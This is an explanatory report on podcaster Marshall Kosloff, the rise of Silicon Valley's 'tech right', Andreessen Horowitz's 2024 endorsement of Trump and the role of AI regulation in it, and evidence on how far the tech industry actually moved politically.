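# Marshall Kosloff on the "Tech Right" and Silicon Valley's Political Realignment

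## Who is Marshall Kosloff, and how did his podcast cover Silicon Valley before 2024?

Marshall Kosloff is an American podcast host and think-tank fellow. His main podcast, *The Realignment*, covers how American politics has changed since Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. He and the journalist Saagar Enjeti started it in August 2019 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Technology has been a regular subject since the first episode. In 2024 several prominent technology founders and investors, including Elon Musk, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, backed Trump's campaign. Their industry had sent 70 to 80 per cent of its political donations to Democrats since about 2000, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right*. By 2024 Kosloff had spent five years interviewing people about the conflict between the American right and Silicon Valley, some of them well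 before they held power.

Kosloff studied political science at the University of Oregon and worked as a researcher on *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*, a PBS interview programme, before he became a media fellow at Hudson. Enjeti was already co-hosting *Rising*, a politics show on Hill TV, according to Hudson Institute's *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows*. Kosloff has since held fellowships in national security and technology at the Clements Center and the Strauss Center, both at the University of Texas, and hosts two further podcasts on foreign policy and defence. He is now Director of Special Projects at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank in Washington, where his work includes the abundance agenda, a programme for building more housing, energy and technology. He also works in technology finance, as an entrepreneur-in-residence at America's Frontier Fund,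 which invests in technologies that bear on national security.

### Realignment, techlash and tech right

A realignment is a lasting change in which groups support which party and in what the parties stand for. In the first episode, according to the Hudson Institute's transcript of *The Realignment* (2019), Kosloff introduced the subject more loosely, as radical shifts in politics and policy that followed Trump's election, populist revolts in Europe and the rise of a more aggressive China. When he asked his guest, J.D. Vance, to describe "the realignment world", Vance began with voters. He said the Republican Party had become more working-class and had drifted away from the largest corporations, while many of its politicians had grown up in the older party and no longer recognised the people who elected them. He thought a governing programme to match the new voters was still a long way off.

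Kosloff's later account is also based on changes among voters. In an interview for WelcomeStack's *The Depolarizers* after the 2024 election, he drew on the work of Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini to argue that class and education were becoming more important to political identity and race less so. On this view, knowing whether a young man in Texas has a degree now helps more in predicting his vote than knowing whether he is Latino or Black. By that standard, a few dozen investors changing sides is hardly a realignment, because they account for very few votes. They can bring a party money, publicity and people to staff a government, but it is unclear whether their move is part of the larger shift or merely happened at the same time.

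"Techlash" is the press's word for the turn of politicians, journalists and the public against large technology companies from the late 2010s. Critics on the left worried mostly about monopoly, while those on the right worried mostly about censorship. The techlash's peak in the news overlapped with the podcast's first two seasons. For *Framing Big Tech*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2021) collected more than 700 articles from 2019 and 2020 on the movement to break up or restrain Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple.

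The tech right consists of the technology founders and investors who support the American right. According to RealClearBooks, the phrase seems to come from a 2023 essay by the political writer Richard Hanania, *Understanding the Tech Right*. Hanania wanted a replacement for TESCREAL, an acronym that critics of the industry had coined for a cluster of futurist philosophies. His examples included Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, the investor Balaji Srinivasan, and Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, who were then supporting Ron DeSantis for president rather than Trump. He described the group as combining the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. Its members favoured free markets and tough policing. Unlike most libertarians, they also supported public spending on science, and unlike most Republicans, they were relaxed about immigration. Hanania doubted that they could be called conservative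 "to any meaningful extent".

Hanania attributed the group's turn to politics to what he called the Great Awokening, a hostile press, disorder in San Francisco and long pandemic restrictions in California. He did not list fear of AI regulation, and he mentioned AI mainly to remark that some of the group thought the people warning of catastrophe had a good argument. That omission is relevant to later accounts that give regulation a leading part, but Hanania was a declared sympathiser who drew on his own acquaintance with the people he described, and he did not try to measure anyone's motives.

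The label "tech right" has never been quite settled. The podcast used a similar one some time before Hanania's essay, when The Realignment's *162*, an interview with Peter Thiel's biographer Max Chafkin, was subtitled "What the Rise of the Silicon Valley Right Means for America". Srinivasan, whom Hanania had counted as a member, objected to "tech right" because the group's position was relative. *Neither Left nor Right but Tech* quotes him as saying that technologists stood to the right of the Democrats but might soon find themselves on "the internationalist left of the Republicans". Hanania also grew less enthusiastic. In *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken*, whose title borrows the name of a pseudonymous pro-Trump account, Hanania (2024) recalled his hope that the tech right would make conservatives smarter, and admitted that he had not foreseen everything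 that would come of the association.

### The right against Big Tech

Vance spoke with the two hosts at a conference on national conservatism in Washington, four years before Hanania's essay and five years before he became Trump's running mate. He had written a bestselling memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, and was also a venture capitalist. He had worked for Thiel at Mithril Capital and was managing partner of Rise of the Rest, a fund that looked for companies in the American heartland. The hostility to technology companies at the start of the programme therefore came from inside the industry.

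Vance told Kosloff that Thiel had influenced much of his thinking on the subject. Vance said American law and investors rewarded software too well and everything else too poorly, so the country got new apps for parking and dog-walking but no cheaper energy, faster travel or cure for Alzheimer's disease. He attributed part of the problem to Chinese theft of intellectual property. If a competitor can steal a drug company's patented molecule, the research behind it may never pay for itself, whereas nobody can steal Facebook's advantage of already having everyone's friends on it. Investors who fear theft will therefore prefer the next Facebook to the next drug. This argument probably overstates the effect of theft, because a patent still protects a drug in the American market whatever a copyist does in China, and investors would have liked network effects anyway.

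Vance used this to argue for government action, which was the more startling part for a Republican audience in 2019. To conservatives who objected to industrial policy, he replied that the country already had one, "whether they like it or not". His example was Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, which he said gave Google and Facebook protection that other businesses lacked. He also contrasted the neuroscientists whom technology companies pay to make their products more attractive with those trying to cure dementia. The first group earned more, but he was comfortable saying that their work was worth less. He did not want a government venture fund, but he wanted public research money to create better jobs for people working on the harder problem of curing dementia.

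Kosloff then remarked that Big Tech came up so often on the right because of the argument over bias, and asked whether conservatives had a problem on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Vance thought they did. He cited evidence he had seen about search results and what employees said off the record, but named no study. He conceded that conservative messages still got out on some platforms, but worried that in a closely divided country, a company able to move two per cent of voters could change history. He offered nothing to show that bias on that scale existed.

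Vance kept bias apart from what he called the "basic morality problem". He cited a report that YouTube had been steering people towards child pornography, and said he was all for using political power to stop it. Few libertarians would disagree, since the material is already illegal, so the example does little to show how far a government guided by an idea of the common good should go in regulating lawful content. He was vaguer still about his other remedy, changing Section 230 along the lines of a bill by Senator Josh Hawley. He complained that the companies acted like publishers while the law treated them as platforms, but the statute makes no such distinction. It protects websites that select and remove users' posts as well as those that leave them all up.

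Kosloff mostly asked questions, but at one point he told Vance, "The phrase we're not hearing is the individual." He said twentieth-century conservatives had learned from Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman to organise society around that idea. Nobody in the conversation was proposing to find an entrepreneur and leave him free to work. Vance answered with the example of his grandmother, who he said deserved praise for her good choices, though policy might still have lightened her burdens. Entrepreneurs weren't mentioned again, which is odd to read now, given the courtship between conservative politicians and tech entrepreneurs in 2024.

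The critics did not go unopposed on the programme. Hudson announced that the columnist George Will would appear in the second episode to discuss, among other things, what part government should play in regulating technology. For the third episode of *The Realignment*, Enjeti and Kosloff brought together Matt Stoller of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and Zach Graves, head of policy at the Lincoln Network, to talk about the origins of the populist backlash against Silicon Valley. People outside the right, such as Stoller, shared the complaint.

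Episode 9, "The Conservative Case for Regulating Big Tech", featured Rachel Bovard of the Internet Accountability Project, a conservative group that campaigns against the large platforms. Enjeti and Kosloff summarised her as arguing that technology companies can threaten privacy and free speech as much as government can. She was blunter in January 2021 on The Federalist's *The Right's Constant Uphill Battle Against Big Tech* (2021), where she said that a citizen could now be "impoverished by corporate private business". Her argument removes the usual conservative reason for leaving companies alone. If limited government is meant to protect people from coercion, and private firms can coerce them just as well, the principle may call for regulation where it once forbade it. The argument overlooks that a citizen can close an account with a company but not with the state. How much this difference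 matters depends on how many real alternatives the citizen has.

Klon Kitchen, who worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, appeared in episode 22. The Hudson Institute billed his appearance as a debate on how the right should respond to the power of the big companies. Some at Heritage resisted Bovard's kind of remedy. Kitchen's colleagues Bakst and Beaumont-Smith (2020), in *A Conservative Guide to the Antitrust and Big Tech Debate*, agreed that dominant platforms stifled some conservative speech but called antitrust "the wrong tool" and warned that some proposals would expand federal control over the economy.

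By the summer of 2020 the disagreement had become bitter. The Washington Times (2020) described a rift between conservatives who felt victimised by social media and the free-market thinkers who had long guided the movement. Google had threatened to remove The Federalist, a conservative website, from its advertising platform, and the site's co-founder, Ben Domenech, complained that no scholar from the American Enterprise Institute or the libertarian Cato Institute had defended it. That season of the podcast ended with *The Realignment Ep. 41*, in which Brendan Carr, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, discussed how the right should approach Big Tech and free speech. Trump later made Carr the commission's chairman.

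### The investors arrive

On 29 July 2020, Kosloff announced in a post for the Lincoln Network (2020) that the podcast would give more attention to technology policy and go from one episode a week to two. He wrote that his favourite episodes so far had been those on Silicon Valley's effects on American society, "positive and negative". The first two guests after the change were the investors Srinivasan, who discussed the conflict between the industry and the journalists who covered it, and Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. Hanania's essay mentioned both men three years later.

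The investors were not all from one party. In The Realignment's *Ep. 91*, Swati Mylavarapu and Matt Rogers, co-founders of the investment group Incite, discussed Silicon Valley after Trump, the future of the Democratic Party, and what the episode called the challenge of fixing broken systems "when one benefits from the status quo".

David Sacks followed in episode 100, which The Realignment's *100* (2021) dates to 16 February 2021, a few weeks after the major platforms had suspended Trump. Sacks was a founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures and a host of *All-In*, a podcast by and for investors. The Realignment listed three subjects: the campaign to recall Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor; the industry's future in China; and how to protect speech online. Online speech had been a conservative grievance against technology companies since the first episode, and now a technology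 investor was raising it too. In an unfriendly profile, The New Republic later described Sacks as "quietly becoming the leading practitioner of a new right-wing sensibility", which it portrayed as sceptical of foreign wars and, in domestic politics, more a set of angry poses than a programme.

Mike Solana, a vice-president at Thiel's firm Founders Fund and the author of the newsletter *Pirate Wires*, returned to The Realignment in episode *235*. He and Kosloff discussed speech on the platforms, Musk, the role of government, and how Silicon Valley's wealth and power differed from that of the Gilded Age. Speech was thus at least one subject that critics of Big Tech and technology investors had in common. But investors could appear on the podcast and criticise the largest technology firms without having changed their views. Thiel was already attacking Google at the 2019 conference where Vance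 gave his interview, and an investor in young companies has commercial reasons to dislike the dominant ones.

### Who paid for the programme, and where Kosloff stands

Solana was also introduced as a new board member of the Lincoln Network, a group that tried to bring technologists and right-of-centre policymakers together and had been the podcast's partner since the summer of 2020. The group later renamed itself the Foundation for American Innovation and continued to support the podcast. *The Realignment* has had three successive institutional homes: Hudson, the Foundation and, since September 2025, the Niskanen Center, which lists Kosloff alone as host.

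The arrangement matters most when a guest comes from the organisation behind the programme. Host and guest then both benefit if the organisation's ideas look important, and it becomes more awkward to ask questions that would embarrass it. The problem extends beyond board members. Kosloff moderated panels at the Foundation's own conference, Reboot 2024, and released one of them, on Silicon Valley's move to the right, as an episode of The Realignment (2024). When a fellow of the Foundation tells him what technologists want from Washington, that fellow is part of the effort to bring technologists and Washington together. Nothing suggests that any sponsor dictated what Kosloff said, and Graves had been a guest a year before the partnership began. But some guests came from the sponsors' circles, so a count of guests is poor evidence of what Silicon Valley as a whole was thinking.

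Kosloff's politics have moved over the same period from the centre-right to the centre-left. In the months after the 2024 election, before Niskanen took on the podcast, he spoke about his years among conservatives in the interview with WelcomeStack, whose publishers want to build a centrist faction in the Democratic Party. He said that "spending all this time on the right" had taught him how good conservatives were at finding talent. His examples were Vance, who had received a think-tank fellowship and help in starting a non-profit, and students, who could get paid to read Tocqueville. Left-of-centre students who took him for a centrist had written to ask why nobody offered them the same. He found this frustrating and wanted the centre to find "JD Vance people" of its own.

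He moved left without siding with the Democratic Party's economic populists. He told WelcomeStack that Democrats had already tried blaming inflation on corporate greed, and that it hadn't worked because Republicans could tell a more persuasive story about Joe Biden's spending. In June 2026, Podfriend's listing for *The Realignment* showed him appearing at WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats, with Niskanen senior fellow Steve Teles to discuss the difference between good and bad moderation.

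## Why did the founders of Andreessen Horowitz back Trump, and how much did AI regulation matter?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. Both had been Democrats for most of their careers. On 5 July 2024 they published an essay on what startups needed from government, and eleven days later they released a podcast endorsing Trump. They gave three main reasons: a proposed tax on unrealised gains, federal action against cryptocurrency companies, and AI regulation. They spent more of the podcast on AI than on either of the other two, but Andreessen said the tax proposal had finally persuaded him. After the election he gave AI a larger role in his explanation.

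Kosloff is not known to have commented directly on the endorsement in his podcast or its newsletter between July and December 2024. The closest he came was a Reboot 2024 panel with Teddy Schleifer of The New York Times and the analyst Samo Burja, but The Realignment's description of that episode does not mention Andreessen Horowitz. Evidence of the founders' reasons therefore has to come from their own statements and from news coverage.

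### The Little Tech agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) began their argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* with the claim that American power rests on technology, the economy and the military, each of which supports the other two. New technology makes the economy grow, growth pays for research and weapons, and the military keeps the country safe enough to keep inventing. They believed that most of the important technology comes from startups, which they called Little Tech to distinguish them from established Big Tech companies.

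They then argued that large companies use government to keep startups out through regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves. If a rule costs every company $5 million a year to obey, Google can easily afford it, but a startup with $10 million in the bank will not last long. Andreessen and Horowitz concluded that bad policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and said a16z would judge politicians on this issue alone. They named no candidate in the essay, but said the firm would support politicians of any party who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it and work with the undecided.

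The argument about regulatory capture is familiar and often right, but the founders' evidence that capture was hurting the country is weaker. They pointed out that productivity grows more slowly now than it did before the 1970s. That slowdown began about half a century before the policies they opposed, however, and software was among the less regulated American industries for most of that time.

Andreessen and Horowitz said regulators had used investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies and were preparing to do the same to AI. They said agencies were pressing banks to drop founders the agencies disliked. They also complained that defence and intelligence agencies favoured established contractors, that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups, and that the administration wanted to tax unrealised gains.

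The complaint about acquisitions fits awkwardly with the rest. A venture fund makes money when a company it partly owns is sold or goes public, so a blocked sale can cost it a great deal. But buying smaller companies also helps the tech giants stay dominant. Andreessen and Horowitz had invested in Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, and Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. The essay did not address how venture capitalists' interests can conflict with competition.

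### The endorsement

Andreessen had probably made up his mind before the essay appeared. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that he had spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June. On 8 July the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The podcast followed on 16 July, three days after a gunman tried to kill Trump and one day after Trump chose Vance as his running mate. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) presented the podcast as a comparison of the two candidates' policies on Little Tech. Biden left the race on 21 July.

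In The Ben & Marc Show (2024), the founders spent about 20 minutes of their hour and a half on AI, or 23 including a chapter on military uses, according to the published chapter times. They spent about 15 minutes on crypto and 13 on tax, though tax was the longest single chapter. Acquisitions had no chapter. These times are a poor measure of motive, since a complicated subject takes longer to explain than a simple one.

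Andreessen called the Biden Treasury's proposed tax on unrealised gains "the final straw", Hetzner reported for Fortune in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. The proposal set a minimum tax of 25 per cent on the incomes of people worth more than $100 million, and it would have counted as income any rise in the value of assets they had not sold. Suppose a founder's shares cost her almost nothing, and new investors then buy into the company at a price that makes her stake worth $200 million. She would owe $50 million, and if she had no cash, she would have to sell about a quarter of her stake. Andreessen said nobody would start a company on those terms when Google paid well in cash, and that venture capital would end.

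The actual proposal was gentler than that. It spread the first bill over nine years, or about $5.6 million a year in this example. People with more than four-fifths of their wealth in assets that do not trade on a market, including most startup founders, could also delay the tax on those assets until they sold them, but would then owe an extra charge. Biden had been proposing versions of the tax since 2022 without getting one through Congress, and Republicans controlled the House. It was still a real proposal, and it would have applied to Andreessen's own fortune as well as those of the founders he spoke for.

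On crypto, the founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of suing companies one at a time without giving them clear rules. Hetzner also described their anger at Biden's veto of a measure, supported by some Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer, that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. He noted that the founders said nothing about the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had given regulators a good reason to look harder at the industry.

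Judged by donations alone, crypto mattered much more to a16z than AI regulation did. Chapman and Allison found that the firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a political fund that backs or opposes candidates according to their position on crypto. Andreessen personally gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump funds, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. But Fairshake supported candidates of both parties, and the AI industry did not yet have a comparable fund. The donations are therefore better evidence of how much a16z cared about crypto law than of why its founders preferred Trump to Biden.

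The two men also came to differ over the election. In October, when Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told a16z's staff that he and his wife would donate to groups supporting Harris, an old friend of theirs. He still objected to the Biden administration's technology policies.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its strictest requirements applied to companies that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department, explain how they were protecting the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too, but the order did not require anyone to get a licence. It also told the department to study the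 risks and benefits of open models, whose weights anybody can download.

Andreessen told his listeners that the administration was about to create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of a few large companies. The fear is partly reasonable, because big companies can pay for lawyers and testing that small ones often can't afford. A rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse would also be hardest on open models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it, but a developer who has released the weights can do neither. a16z had a financial stake in open models because it had led an investment in Mistral, a French company known for them.

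The order itself did little of this. In 2024 a training run above the threshold would have cost something like $100 million, more than nearly any startup could afford. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model of that summer, used less than half the operations needed to trigger a report. Andreessen and Horowitz also complained that regulating the technology, rather than its uses, would eventually mean banning kinds of mathematics, and Andreessen worried that linear algebra would become a state secret. But a threshold on computing power doesn't restrict mathematics, and it applies only to a handful of very large projects.

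Their case is stronger as a prediction about future regulation. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, and a government that collects reports may later want to require permits. But the first real evidence contradicted that prediction. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the endorsement, the Commerce Department published its study of open models and recommended monitoring them but not restricting them.

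The contest was also less clearly between small and large companies than the founders suggested. In November, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) discussed a joint statement on AI policy that a16z had made with the heads of Microsoft, one of the most established technology companies.

### The meeting in May 2024

Andreessen has given several accounts of a visit to Washington in May 2024, when he and Horowitz talked to Biden officials about AI. He had already said in the July podcast that when they objected that the government could not control mathematics, an official replied that it had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do so again. Even if the official made this comparison, it was loose, because American law kept the design of nuclear weapons secret while most physicists went on publishing.

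Andreessen's account of the meetings grew after Trump won. In November, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had advised him not to bother funding AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three companies and would control them. When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen smiled and answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying", and TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that they had played a key part in his decision to back Trump. A month later he told The New York Times that a16z had got involved in politics because of the threat to AI, in a passage reprinted in Mind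 Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*.

The accounts are not entirely consistent. In July Andreessen had asked whether the administration was acting out of ignorance or malevolence, and whether it meant to set up a cartel. If senior officials had told him two months earlier that they intended to leave only two or three companies, he already knew, though he may have been asking for effect. The meeting also can't have been what first took the firm into politics, because Horowitz had announced in 2023 that a16z would back candidates who shared its view of technology. Biden's order came shortly before that announcement and could have prompted it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* traces Andreessen's argument against regulation further back, to his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published two weeks before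 Biden signed the order.

In remarks reproduced in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz said the people they had met included White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. He did not say which of them, if any, had made the threats. The White House did not reply when Hetzner (2024) asked about the Rogan interview for *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half*.

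The bluntest denial came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account, he said, "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he had been in rooms with the administration and other AI companies, and nobody had ever proposed limiting the field to a few of them. He had a stake in the matter, because OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, and he had not been at Andreessen's meeting. But he was also critical of the administration, and doubted that it was competent enough for such a plan.

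Both men may have been honest. An official might have predicted that only two or three companies would be able to afford the most advanced models, and that the government would supervise them closely. A worried investor could easily have heard that prediction as a plan. Nobody has published notes or a recording that would settle the matter. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, David Sacks endorsed the story in March 2026, when he was Trump's AI adviser, but added only that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Their later jobs are not evidence of what they said in May 2024.

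Andreessen's quarrel with the Democrats also began well before any of this. In January 2025 he told the Hoover Institution that things had started to go wrong in 2013, when young employees at technology companies became politically active and the companies began to define hate speech and misinformation. Until then, he said, there had been an unspoken deal: founders built companies, got rich and gave the money away, and politicians and the press admired them for it. He admitted that this account was partly hindsight, and he still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. But he said he had doubts about the Democrats by 2018 or 2019, years before the AI order.

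### A Democratic bill and a Democratic veto

Democrats were divided over California's SB 1047, so the dispute over AI regulation was not simply one between the parties. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. a16z campaigned against the bill. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

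Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, had also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, by then one of Trump's largest backers, supported it, and Fortune (2024) noted after the election that this left the new administration's AI policy uncertain. Newsom complained that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. His complaint was close to a16z's argument for regulating uses instead of technology.

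The founders could not have taken the veto into account in July, because it was still ten weeks away. Their fears were not foolish, since Democrats had written and passed the bill and only the governor stopped it. But the governor was also a Democrat, and his reasons were much like the founders', so an investor worried about AI rules in 2024 had allies and opponents in both parties. The parties differed more clearly in Washington, where Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order.

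### What Trump did with the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the founders had asked, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. An order of 2 June 2026 went some way in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported that it lets the government examine powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but the administration kept the details private after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it amounted to a "de facto licensing regime" and would be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Andreessen had warned about this kind of arrangement, in which large AI companies help edit unpublished rules.

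Techdirt takes Trump's record as proof that the founders had wanted access and power all along, and some evidence supports this. Horowitz complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that Gary Gensler, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had turned down at least half a dozen requests, whereas Trump had met them. After the election Andreessen spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026 White House officials regularly called a16z before anyone else outside government when they were considering moves on AI. But people who want a policy changed also want access to whoever can change it, and Trump's later decisions are poor evidence of what the founders hoped for two years earlier.

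## How far did Silicon Valley move right, and could Democrats win it back?

Kosloff's panel with the reporter Teddy Schleifer and the analyst Samo Burja at Reboot 2024, in San Francisco that September, covered how far the tech industry had moved right in the Trump era, what part the techlash had played, and whether the Democratic Party could win back the industry's centre after Biden. The Realignment's notes list these subjects but don't give Schleifer's or Burja's position on any of them. Schleifer gave his general views on the first two in other interviews, one about six months before the panel and one about six months after.

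Reboot was a poor place to judge the industry's politics, because the organisers wanted to attract conservatives. City Journal, whose publisher's president was among the speakers, reported this with approval and noted that people kept repeating the word "abundance". Gazetteer SF's *Reboot 2024 promised a ‘New Reality.’ It was mostly conservative bluster* quoted Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, calling technologists and conservatives "kindred spirits". It also criticised moderators who agreed with the speakers for asking soft questions, but did not mention Kosloff. Yet the keynote guest was Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator and a Democrat who wanted San Francisco to elect moderates. People like Tan are presumably the centre that the panel had in mind.

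### How many people moved

Early in 2024, Schleifer told the podcast Tech'ed Up that the main theme of his reporting was the "radicalization of tech leaders". He had gone through a list of donors one fundraiser had recruited for Barack Obama in 2012, and noticed that many were now Republicans. Others still called themselves Democrats but put their political energy into fighting diversity programmes or disorder in San Francisco. He gave no count, and he also named rich Democrats who had stayed in the party, such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

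In the same interview, Schleifer said he was very sceptical that Musk would ever give large sums to politics. Musk then gave more than $250 million to pro-Trump groups, according to Minkin's *Big Tech spent record sums on lobbying last year*. Since a specialist didn't foresee this a few months earlier, the rightward move at the very top was probably sudden.

Their employees did not do the same. In *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris*, McLymore (2024) reported donations to the two presidential campaigns by September from people at five companies. The totals include owners and close relatives.

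| Company | To Harris | To Trump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $2.16 million | about $55,000 | nearly 40 to 1 |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 | about 12 to 1 |
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 | about 9 to 1 |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 | about 20 to 1 |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | about 33 to 1 |

Musk's own workers did not follow him to the right. Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*, found that staff at X, Tesla and SpaceX had given overwhelmingly to Democrats during the same campaign. But the Harris donations in the table come to just under $6 million, and Musk alone gave more than 40 times that to the Republican side. The industry therefore appears not to have moved if we count people, although it may appear to have moved sharply right if we count dollars.

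Donations exaggerate the Democrats' lead among tech staff, since a Trump supporter at Google has good reason to keep his name off a public list. Votes are a better test because they are secret, though they include residents who don't work in tech. Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump, according to Fortune (2025), which also described ordinary tech workers as still liberal but increasingly nervous and disillusioned. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of the valley, Biden won about 73 per cent in 2020 and Harris about 68 per cent in 2024. The Democratic share fell by about the same amount across California, so the county moved right no faster than the state as a whole. Citing that election, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2025) called the valley "liberal to the core", which is fair as a description of its voters.

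The industry's routine giving hardly changed either. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 80 per cent of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, which is at the top of the range for the past 25 years. The estimate almost certainly leaves out Musk's $250 million, which could fit into the remaining 20 per cent only if the sector had given at least $1.25 billion in total.

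Executives' politics are harder to classify. Steel (2025), in *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, estimated the politics of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 companies in all industries. The average leader moved left, largely because newcomers replaced older people, not because individuals changed their minds. Steel explained in a summary for ProMarket that their combined spending still leaned right, which is possible because a few large donors can outweigh thousands of small ones. Citing Steel's work, Jones adds that technology executives used to be fairly united in their giving but are now splitting into left-wing and right-wing factions. The data end in 2022, before the 2024 endorsements, but they suggest that the split had begun before Andreessen and Horowitz changed sides.

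Some of what looked like movement may have been people admitting to opinions they already held. At a March 2025 event covered in The Eagle's *Tara Palmeri, Teddy Schleifer discuss Silicon Valley’s conservative transformation* (2025), Schleifer recalled that Trump's campaign held a Bay Area fundraiser in secret during his first term because the guests feared for their reputations. Even in 2024, Musk got friends to donate first to the group he was funding so that his own name would come out as late as possible. When a stigma lifts, a minority that kept its views private can start expressing them publicly within weeks, without anyone having changed their mind. Nobody has measured how much of the shift was of this kind, and surveys of founders, who could say whether their views had changed, are rare.

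### Three explanations

Liberals usually attribute the shift to some version of the techlash. According to the Ash Center's *How did the Democrats Lose Silicon Valley?*, Obama was asking in 2011 how government could help Silicon Valley. After 2016 many Democrats blamed Facebook for disinformation, and under Biden the party committed itself to much stronger antitrust enforcement. In this account, the founders concluded that their former allies despised them and took their support elsewhere. McGillis (2026) attributes this explanation to writers including Jasmine Sun, Kelsey Piper and Noah Smith. The Washington Post similarly wrote, in an analysis of the 100 richest Americans' donations, that technology's wealthiest had "rebelled against the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry" (quoted in FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires*, 2025).

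An older survey makes the story more plausible. Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* describes how the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and a co-author surveyed more than 600 technology founders. The founders largely supported Democrats and redistribution, but they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats were. A party could keep their support for decades while it talked about taxes and gay marriage, and quickly lose some of them when it started talking about regulating mergers.

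But the techlash came from both parties, and Trump's administration brought antitrust suits against Google and Facebook in 2020. It fell hardest on the largest companies, whose employees stayed with the Democrats, while investors in smaller companies led the move to Trump. The industry also didn't suffer much under Biden, since the Nasdaq index rose by nearly half during his term. McGillis argues that the break began before Biden's presidency. Hostility from Democrats can explain why an investor would stop donating to them, but it takes something more, such as Trump's promises on crypto and AI, to explain why he would start donating to Trump.

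The political scientist Henry Farrell calls this the "spurned lover" theory. John Ganz, who quotes him in Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, thinks pundits use it to blame the left for the election result. Farrell prefers an explanation based on the work of the economist Mark Blyth, who argued that a crisis leaves people unsure where their interests lie and so open to new ideas about them. On this view, venture capitalists moved right in 2024 because a crisis had shaken their idea of what was good for them and the new right offered another, not simply because they noticed that Republicans would make them richer. Farrell's explanation is attractive but hard to test, because almost any change of mind follows some sort of crisis.

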